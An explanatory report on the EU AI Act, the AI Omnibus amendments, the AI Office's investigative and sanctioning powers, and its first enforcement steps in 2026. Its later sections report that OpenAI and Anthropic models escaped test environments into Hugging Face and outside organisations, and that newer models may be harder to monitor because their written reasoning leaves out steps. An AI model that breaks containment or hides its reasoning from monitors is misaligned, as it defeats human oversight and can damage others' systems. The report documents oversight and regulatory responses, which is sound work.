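# AI Regulators in the EU and Its Member States: Their Powers, Their Part in Technical Standards, and Their Scientific Advisers

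## What the new AI laws regulate and who enforces them

An AI regulator is a public body with legal powers over the companies and authorities that develop, sell or use artificial intelligence. In the European Union, those powers come mainly from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes it in its public overview, *AI Act*, as the first comprehensive law on AI anywhere. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and some of those products. Authorities in the member states supervise most other AI systems. In July 2026 the EU's two legislators, the European Parliament and the Council, amended the act through the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which postponed the rules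 for sensitive uses of AI and widened the AI Office's role.

The act covers any provider that places a model or system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and any foreign provider or deployer whose system produces output for use in the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, reproduces the exceptions. They include purely military, defence and national-security uses and systems that exist solely for scientific research. Research, testing and development before a product reaches the market are also exempt, apart from tests in real-world conditions. That exemption matters for the most capable models because a laboratory can use one internally for months before it sells access.

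### A law on the pattern of product safety

The act uses the same method as EU law on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The statute sets broad requirements, technical standards supply the detail, products are checked before sale, and authorities police the market afterwards.

The maker of software that ranks job applications, for example, must deal with risks such as bias, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack, but the statute sets no maximum error rate. European standards bodies turn such requirements into tests and procedures, in documents called harmonised standards. If a maker follows one of these standards, authorities presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. This presumption of conformity applies only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standards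 is voluntary, so the maker may prove compliance another way, at its own expense and with less certainty.

Before job-application software goes on sale, its maker carries out a conformity assessment, which shows whether a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. The maker does this alone, but for some other products an outside organisation, called a notified body, must take part. The maker then applies the CE marking, which also appears on phone chargers. From that point, a market surveillance authority can examine the software and order that it be corrected or withdrawn.

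The method borrowed from product law fits AI unevenly. Product law grew up around physical safety, where engineers can often measure the hazard. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and no technical test can determine how large a gap between male and female applicants is acceptable. The method fits general-purpose models even less well. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, conformity assessment and the CE marking apply only to AI systems, so a provider can release a model without either. One reason is that the first draft of the act did not cover general-purpose models, as the legal scholar Smuha (2025) points out in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*; lawmakers added them as generative AI spread. The act therefore contains a pre-market check for high-risk products and, for models, duties that the AI Office enforces without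 certifying anything in advance.

### Models, systems and the companies responsible for them

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. An AI system is a usable product or component that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. For example, ChatGPT is a system that combines OpenAI's GPT models with an interface and filters.

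The provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The deployer uses a system in its work. Suppose a software firm licenses a GPT model, builds a tool that ranks job applicants and sells it to a bank. OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the bank is the deployer. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is neither a provider nor a deployer, because the act excludes personal, non-professional use.

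A company that turns another firm's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one legally becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's responsibilities. The original provider must then give the new one documentation, a description of known limitations and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

### The tiers, from banned practices to the largest models

The Commission sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and the act regulates models separately.

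The strictest level consists of nine prohibited practices. They include employers using AI to read their staff's emotions, social scoring, harmful manipulation, and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases. The AI Omnibus added the ninth prohibition, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It applies to "nudification" apps made for the purpose, and also to general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

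An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment (such as a program that sorts CVs), exam scoring, credit scoring and biometric identification. A provider may argue that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. Annex I lists existing product laws. AI is high-risk under this annex if it is a product regulated by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside check. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Since the AI Omnibus, features that only add convenience or improve performance no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

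Transparency duties apply where AI could deceive people. The provider of a customer-service chatbot must make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. Deepfakes need a clear label, and synthetic images, video and audio need machine-readable marks, according to Xinhua's report on the Commission's announcement, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Most AI systems, such as spam filters, are subject to none of the duties described so far.

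Every provider of a general-purpose model, such as a language model that other firms build into their software, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also address dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The two OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment are obvious candidates for the systemic-risk category. OpenAI confirmed the break-in in July 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

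One product can be subject to several sets of duties. The bank's ranking tool is a high-risk system, and OpenAI has separate obligations for the language model inside it.

### What binds a company and what merely guides it

The AI Act and the AI Omnibus are both EU regulations, so they bind companies and authorities directly in every member state without needing national legislation. Only Parliament and the Council can change their essential parts.

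A delegated act is a binding law by which the Commission supplements or amends non-essential parts of a regulation. Under the AI Act, either Parliament or the Council can block delegated acts within three months, or six if they extend the period, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt them. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must use delegated acts to specify which high-risk duties it will relax for products whose own safety law already gives equivalent protection.

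An implementing act is also binding, but it sets uniform conditions for applying existing rules, and member-state representatives vote on the draft in a committee. The Commission must use one to organise regulatory sandboxes, the controlled settings in which firms try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. Common specifications, the technical rules that the Commission may write when suitable harmonised standards are missing, are also implementing acts.

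Guidelines carry less weight because they set out how the Commission interprets the law, as in its guidance on the prohibited practices, and a court may interpret it differently. A harmonised standard is also voluntary, but it carries more force than guidelines because following it creates a presumption of conformity. A code of practice creates no such presumption. To demonstrate compliance, providers of general-purpose models can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but authorities may still find that they broke the law. The legislators cited this "limited legal effect" when they removed the Commission's power to approve codes by implementing act. Ignoring a guideline, standard or code is not itself an offence, but it may make it harder for a company to show that it has met the underlying duty.

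### The bodies involved

- The AI Office is the Commission's own arm for AI rather than an independent agency, and every mention of it in the act legally means the Commission.
- The AI Board brings together representatives of the member states, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion when it assesses codes of practice.
- National market surveillance authorities check AI systems on the market and can order providers to correct or withdraw them.
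- National notifying authorities approve and monitor the notified bodies that certify AI systems.
- The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts who advise on general-purpose models and can warn the AI Office of systemic risks.
- The Advisory Forum gives companies and civil society a formal voice, and elected a co-chair from each side on 16 November 2026, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported.
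- CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, are private associations of national standards organisations that write harmonised standards at the Commission's request.

The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. The AI Omnibus also gave it sole authority over AI systems built on a model that the provider or another company in its group developed, and over AI in the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU designates under its Digital Services Act. Exceptions for systems built on a group's own model include regulated products, critical infrastructure, and certain systems of police, border authorities and banks. ChatGPT therefore comes under the AI Office, while the software firm's ranking tool comes under a national authority even though it runs on an OpenAI model. Two authorities can also share responsibility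 for one product. If the bank uses ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises OpenAI as provider and the bank's national authority supervises the bank as deployer. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI systems that the EU's own institutions use.

### The AI Omnibus and the timetable

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The final text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

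The legislators said they delayed the date mainly because the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. 高, citing a European Parliament briefing, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which single contact point they had set up for market surveillance, a step due by 2 August 2025. In the legislators' view, keeping the original date did not justify the costs companies would have faced.

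The legislators delayed the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months and those for Annex I products by 12, and said the package would not reduce protection. That claim is defensible for the delay itself, because rules protect few people while companies cannot yet show that they comply and authorities cannot yet check. It is harder to defend for the transition rule. A high-risk system already on the market when its rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and once one unit has been sold, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Each month of delay therefore adds to the systems that may never have to comply, although those intended for public authorities have a final deadline in 2030.

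Article 113 of the act contains most of the dates. The AI Omnibus replaced the dates for high-risk systems and added one for the new bans. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated text, in which the date for model duties is unchanged.

| Date | What applies | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duty and the first eight prohibitions | Article 113(a) |
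| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers; rules on notifying authorities, governance and most penalties | Article 113(b) |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the AI Office's enforcement powers over model providers, including fines | Article 113, general date |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Articles 113(a) and 111(4) |
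| 2 August 2027 | End of the transition period for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Article 111(3) |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems | Article 113(c)(i) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products | Article 113(c)(ii) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Article 111(2) |

The AI Omnibus took machinery out of the group of products to which the high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

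Under Article 113, the duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information from providers and to fine them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls the twelve months in between a grace period. Summaries of the act often confuse the two dates. AI Law Wiki, for example, gives 2 August 2026 as the date the full duties take effect.

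## How the AI Office investigates and sanctions providers of general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026 the EU has been able to compel a company such as OpenAI or Google to answer questions about its general-purpose models. Since the same day it has also been able to demand access to models for evaluation, order a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act contain these powers. The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

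### An office inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the Commission, and Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of model providers. The Commission must entrust this work to the Office but remains free to reorganise its departments. Officials in the Office may run an investigation from start to finish, but a fine or an order to give access to a model is legally a decision of the Commission. A provider that disputes the decision must therefore sue the Commission.

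Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argued that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed enforcement of the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities apply with uneven resources. The Commission can also draw on its long experience of investigating large companies under competition law and, more recently, the Digital Services Act. The EU's legislators used similar reasoning when they put AI in the largest platforms under the AI Office. This lets one institution examine a model, the chatbot built on it and the platform that offers the chatbot.

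The argument against having the Commission supervise providers of general-purpose models is that it has other business with the same companies. It promotes the use of AI in Europe, negotiates trade agreements for the EU and proposed the delays in the AI Omnibus. The AI Office also combines promotion with supervision. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the Office's scientific work on these models as including "innovation and adoption" as well as testing and evaluation. The Commission also wrote the procedure under which it investigates, decides and fines. The act is stricter about who supervises AI in policing. Member states must choose data protection authorities, which EU law requires to be independent, or bodies appointed under the same conditions.

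Money is another tie. The AI Omnibus entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget procedure.

Court review partly answers the objection. A provider that believes the Commission fined it for political reasons can ask judges to cancel the fine. Judges can do much less if the Commission spares a company to avoid a trade dispute, because every power in Articles 91 to 93 is discretionary and none has a deadline. An independent agency would have the same discretion, but its head would have fewer reasons to use it for political ends.

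### How a case begins

The Office can start work without a complaint. Under Article 89, it may monitor any model provider and check whether those relying on a code of practice follow it. The Scientific Panel can prompt an inquiry with a qualified alert, and a national market surveillance authority can ask the Commission to use its powers when the authority needs help with its own case, but neither body can force the Commission to act.

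Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, known as downstream providers, have a formal right to complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains the procedure. For example, a firm whose software uses a GPT model to rank job applicants could complain if OpenAI failed to supply the information that the act requires. The firm would send the Commission a signed form, in any official EU language, explaining why it counts as a downstream provider and what OpenAI had done wrong. The complaint must concern the model duties in Articles 53 to 55, such as documentation, copyright policy and, for the most advanced models, safety.

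The firm cannot complain anonymously. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but a small company may still hesitate to report the supplier its product depends on. People who work with a model provider can report anonymously through the Commission's separate whistleblower tool.

Members of the public have no equivalent right to complain about models. The Office's general complaint tool covers the AI systems it supervises. A novelist who suspects that a provider ignored its copyright duties can write to the Office, but Article 89 gives her no formal standing unless she also builds products on the model. If a downstream provider's complaint led the Commission to open formal proceedings, the Commission must also let that company comment before closing them without a fine.

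### Talks before formal powers

The Office may invite a provider to a "structured dialogue" before requesting information, access or corrective measures. Before an evaluation, for example, officials can ask how the company tested the model and what safeguards it has. The Office does not have to offer a dialogue, and declining one is not among the grounds for a fine listed in the act, but a provider that declines can expect a formal request instead.

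In its published answers to questions about the act, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not sufficient. It has held such dialogues since the duties on model providers took effect in 2025 and expected to intensify them after August 2026.

There is a good case for these dialogues, because officials and engineers can clear up a misunderstanding in a meeting faster than lawyers can in correspondence, and a company may be more open when it is not defending itself against a fine. But outsiders cannot see what, if anything, the company promised. Christoph warns that if dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office is reluctant to confront them.

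### Requests for information

The Commission can send a formal request under Article 91 whenever it needs information to judge whether a provider complies, even if it does not suspect a breach. It may ask for the documentation that the act requires the provider to keep, or for any other information it needs for the assessment. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to send a request, if the panel gives sound reasons. Companies that have not signed the code of practice can expect more requests and more detailed questions, Christoph notes, citing the Commission's guidelines.

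Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. The provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for any mistake. Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission sets deadlines case by case, taking account of the interests involved, and can extend a deadline if the provider gives good reasons before it expires. Providers reply electronically. A file that officials cannot open counts as not received, but they must tell the sender promptly and allow time to fix it.

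Under the rules for general-purpose models, a provider that receives a request for information "shall supply the information requested", according to the European Commission's *Article 91*, which reproduces the consolidated text. These rules do not distinguish, as regulators often do, between a simple request, which a company may decline, and a binding decision, which it must obey. Simple requests belong to the Office's separate powers over AI systems, under which a company may decline to answer but can be fined for a false answer.

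A model provider can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently refuses an Article 91 request or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly. The same maximum applies to breaches of the underlying duties. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or EUR 7.5 million for withholding information or access. That lower maximum is in Article 99 and applies there to false information about AI systems. Article 101, which governs fines on model providers, does not include it.

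### Testing the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 if documents are not enough to determine whether the provider complies. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate a danger at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert, without first showing that written answers were inadequate. It must consult the AI Board first in both cases. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

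To obtain access, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies what the provider must open up, by what technical means and by when. The European Commission's implementing regulation lists several forms of access, each useful for a different purpose:

- Through a programming interface, or API, evaluators send the model prompts and receive its answers, much as business customers do.
- Internal access lets them use the model as the provider's staff can, perhaps without the filters that customers encounter.
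- The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. With a copy, evaluators can run the model themselves and test, for instance, whether a little retraining removes its safeguards.
- Source code shows how the provider's software works.
- Access to the hosting infrastructure lets evaluators examine the machines and software on which the model runs.
- Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model. They could use this to study what happens inside it as it produces an answer.

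The Commission may demand any level of access that the provider's own employees have, or more. It can set minimum speeds and capacity, since an evaluation that needs thousands of prompts would fail if the provider allowed only a few an hour. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity where necessary to protect the test, since a provider that could read the questions could train its model to pass it.

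The access the Commission requests must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights just to check a summary of training data. It would have a much stronger case if it suspected that the model had dangerous capabilities that ordinary prompts did not reveal.

A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million. Articles 88 to 94 give the Commission no express power to enter a provider's offices or copy the weights by force. If an American company keeps its weights on servers in the United States and refuses to cooperate, the Commission must rely on the threat of a fine or of restrictions on sales in the EU.

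### Orders to change, restrict or withdraw a model

Article 93 allows the Commission to require changes where they are "necessary and appropriate". It can tell a provider to correct a breach of the general duties for general-purpose models, such as keeping documentation. It can demand measures against a systemic risk, such as stronger safeguards against misuse, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk at EU level. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These measures are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply.

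The evaluation requirement could slow safety orders. The Office must consult the Board, obtain access and run its tests before the Commission can demand new safeguards, and AI companies replace their leading models several times a year. Article 93 does not attach the same condition to a restriction or withdrawal, so on a literal reading the Commission could take a model off the market without the evaluation it would need to order new safeguards. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for the more drastic step, because EU measures must be proportionate.

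The terms "withdrawal" and "recall" come from product law, under which a manufacturer withdraws goods by stopping deliveries and recalls them by taking them back from customers. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can achieve much the same result by cutting off access in the EU. A recall would be far less effective for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the provider cannot delete copies on other people's machines.

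A provider of a model with systemic risk can try to avoid an order by offering commitments during the structured dialogue. The Commission may make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules. Settlement can put safeguards in place sooner, but it leaves other providers without a ruling on what the law requires. If the provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

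The European Commission's implementing regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it has opened proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, but the evidence only has to show a breach at first sight.

The Commission's power to order interim measures is open to legal challenge. The Commission adopted the implementing regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which let it set arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for cases that may end in a fine. Neither provision mentions interim measures, so a provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislators had not granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation merely provides for urgent cases. This argument is stronger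 for a short restriction on sales than for other emergency orders, which Article 93 allows only on narrower grounds.

### From preliminary findings to a fine

The Commission can request information, test a model and demand changes without opening formal proceedings. It opens proceedings when it is considering a fine, and must send the provider its preliminary findings before deciding.

The provider has at least 21 days to submit written observations. These may be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes of supporting evidence, in type no smaller than 12 points. The Commission may disregard anything that arrives late. The implementing regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, so the provider has to argue even technical points in writing, such as whether an evaluation measured a dangerous capability.

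Once it has the preliminary findings, the provider can also ask to see the evidence. The Commission then gives it every document the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the provider engages and names in advance, can normally read all the documents on the accessible file without redactions, but may not pass the contents to the provider. These restrictions protect companies that supplied information about their own products, perhaps including the provider's competitors, but they also mean that the provider's engineers, who may be best able to spot a technical error, see only the redacted version.

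The outside advisers have one week to ask the Commission to release more material to the provider. The Commission may do so only in exceptional cases, if the material is indispensable to the defence. Neither the provider nor its advisers can see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with the AI Board, the Scientific Panel or national authorities.

After considering the response, the Commission may close the case or impose a fine. Article 101, in the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, allows a fine only if the Commission finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the relevant rules of the act, mishandled a request for information, refused access for an evaluation or failed to carry out a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is the same for all of these.

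The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds EUR 500 million. A provider with turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million, and one with turnover of EUR 200 million up to EUR 15 million. Christoph calculates that the limit for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed EUR 9 billion. He points out that the percentage is lower than the 4% under the EU's data protection law and the 6% under the Digital Services Act.

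Small model providers face the highest maximum fines relative to their size. In theory, a start-up with turnover of EUR 5 million could be fined EUR 15 million. For breaches involving AI systems, the act limits fines on small and medium-sized firms to the lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum, so the same start-up's maximum fine would usually be EUR 150,000. Article 101 has no such rule for model providers. It requires the Commission to keep fines proportionate and to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, which should rule out a ruinous fine for a minor mistake. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in a code of practice.

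The largest providers can afford even a heavy fine. Many would probably be more afraid of an order to withdraw a model, because it would interrupt service to every customer in the EU.

The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. If the breach continues, the period begins when it stops. Certain steps restart the five-year period, including a request for information, a request for access, the opening of proceedings and an invitation to a structured dialogue. The total cannot normally exceed ten years.

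If a provider ended a breach in September 2026 and received a request for information about it in March 2028, the Commission would have until March 2033 to fine the provider. Further steps could extend that deadline to September 2036. The period stops running while a Commission decision is before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period too.

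### Review by the Court of Justice

A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice. The Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, which means that it can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

For other decisions, such as an order to provide access or withdraw a model, judges examine whether the Commission acted lawfully and can annul the decision if it did not. Under the EU Treaties, bringing a case does not suspend the decision, so a provider that wants to keep selling a model in the meantime must ask the court for a suspension. Timing matters even more in a dispute over access, because evaluators would still know what they had learned from the weights if the court later annulled the order.

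### Separate powers over AI systems

The AI Omnibus gave the Office different, and in several ways stronger, powers over the AI systems it supervises, such as ChatGPT. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets them out in Articles 75a to 75d of the amended act. The Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority. It can open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and must then notify the company.

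| | General-purpose models | AI systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Formal right to complain | Downstream providers | Any person or organisation |
| Requests for information | Provider must answer | Company may decline a simple request but must obey a decision |
| Entry to premises | No express power | On-site inspections in the EU |
| Binding commitments | Measures against systemic risk | Measures to comply with any relevant rule |
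| Maximum fine for a large company | 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | 7% or EUR 35 million for prohibited practices; 3% or EUR 15 million for most other breaches, whichever is higher |
| Daily penalties | No express power | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Publication of decisions | No express duty | Required for commitments and findings of non-compliance |

During an inspection, officials may enter the company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy its data and records, and question staff. They may seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary.

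Some member states require a judge to authorise an inspection by the AI Office. The judge may check that the proposed measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask the Office why it suspects a breach. The judge may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision is lawful. This prevents 27 national court systems from applying different tests, but it leaves the judge with limited information when deciding whether to authorise the inspection.

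The Office can also order a company to preserve data, give access to its system and explain how the system works. If the Office finds a breach, it may recover the full cost of the related supervision, including staff and technical resources. That could ease the pressure on its budget, but only after it has done the work and proved the breach.

The Office can impose daily penalties to make a company comply when it refuses an inspection, ignores a binding request, fails to take corrective action or breaks a commitment. The European Parliament and Council set the maximum at 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" for each day. Read literally, this might allow 5% of a whole year's turnover every day. A company with turnover of EUR 20 billion would then owe EUR 1 billion a day, which would equal its annual turnover after 20 days. The same paragraph requires penalties to be proportionate,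 so the sensible reading is 5% of average daily turnover.

On that reading, a company with annual turnover of EUR 20 billion has a daily turnover of about EUR 54.8 million and faces a maximum penalty of about EUR 2.74 million a day. Thirty days of refusal would cost it up to EUR 82 million. After 219 days the total could reach EUR 600 million, which is the company's maximum fine for most breaches. A company with annual turnover of EUR 200 million would owe at most about EUR 27,400 a day.

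Article 101 refers to a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors that determine the amount of a fine, and the European Commission's implementing regulation includes such payments in its rules on limitation periods. Neither expressly empowers the Commission to impose them on a model provider. If a provider refused access to a model for months, the Commission could fine it for the refusal but would have difficulty defending a daily charge in court.

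The Office therefore has more ways to put pressure on OpenAI over ChatGPT than over the GPT models inside it. But it may be able to use documents from an inspection of ChatGPT as evidence about a GPT model, because Article 75a permits it to use the information it collects for any purpose of the AI Act, including the model rules. However, the Office must tell the company the subject and purpose of each inspection, and OpenAI could contest an inspection that claimed to be about the chatbot but was really about the model.

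## The first enforcement actions, August to November 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to demand answers. The date comes from Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. News reports often give later dates because they count from the Commission's public statements. A spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August, when *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) described them as the Commission's first regulatory move under the act. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026), a report by the AFP news agency, relies on a Commission statement of 1 September. Reports of requests in October mostly concern a second set of questions, which the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about particular incidents.

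### What the Office asked in August

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request, but the Commission did not publish their names. In October its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told the German news agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

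The questions dealt mostly with safety and copyright, a Commission spokesman told AFP. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55, Mätzler reports. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes two speeches in which Virkkunen gave more detail. On 9 October she said the requests covered security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Five days later, in Dublin, she also mentioned external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. If a company says its own tests found a model safe, the Office can ask whether anyone without a stake in the release checked the result. After release, companies need monitoring to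 detect misuse and stop it.

Mätzler infers from the questions that the Office expects providers to have prepared during the grace period. They should have worked out whether their models are general-purpose and whether they carry systemic risk, written the documentation and appointed a representative. They should also have signed the code of practice or found another way to comply with its three chapters.

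The document was titled "Simple request for information", which could have misled a recipient, because companies may decline simple requests in EU competition cases but not requests under Article 91. A provider that did not reply because of the title could ask the Commission to reduce a fine for that reason, but would have difficulty arguing that it did not have to reply. In her dpa interview, Virkkunen described the requests to the Chinese firms as binding.

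Sending formal requests so early and so widely does not fit well with the preference for technical dialogue in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. An official also promised "constructive dialogue" in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Talks with more than 30 companies had probably not already failed, so the August requests look more like a survey of the market, which gives the Office a written starting point for each provider. Companies also have more reason to be careful in a formal reply than in a meeting, because they can be fined if the reply is misleading.

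According to Mätzler, the Office also opened its complaint tool, its channel for downstream providers and its whistleblower tool, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The whistleblower tool may prove the most useful for learning about events inside a laboratory, because customers cannot notice a test that goes wrong unless the model damages somebody else's systems.

### The questions about escaped agents

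In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real systems. In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions by its models on real websites, during evaluations and internal use.

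The EU said little at first. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, complained to Tech Policy Press that Europe had been silent about the first autonomous intrusion on record. The Commission could not yet compel answers, but it was free to comment publicly.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report in detail, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent requests because it judged the documents insufficient. In this case the Office did seek cooperation before using compulsion, as it had announced it would.

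After 9 October, the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic questions specific to the incidents. These covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, says that the Scientific Panel had contributed to the questions since a special meeting on 9 October.

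The Office asked about every instance, including any that the companies had not made public. Bot Mutiny reports that members of the panel had told Virkkunen that many incidents might be going unreported. The question also puts the companies at some legal risk, because they could be fined for an incomplete answer, such as one that leaves out a known escape.

The Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's summary of an article in the news outlet Rapporteur. Developers supervise AI agents partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. If newer models leave important steps out of that text, or reason in a form people cannot read, a company may not learn of an escape until the victim contacts it. A safety plan that depends on this kind of monitoring would then be less effective than when the company wrote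 it.

Both companies replied. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against them, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats the report and cites a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Headlines since October about an EU "investigation" therefore refer to these requests. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company or fined either one.

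### Whether the act covers an escape before release

According to the Euronews report, both incidents happened during testing, before the companies had placed the models on the EU market. Under Article 2(8), the act does not apply to research, testing or development of models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The definition of a general-purpose AI model, which SpringLex's *Preamble Recitals* reproduces, also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. On a literal reading, an unreleased model under test is therefore not a general-purpose AI model, and Article 55 would impose no duties on its developer for that model.

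Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. He also thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped.

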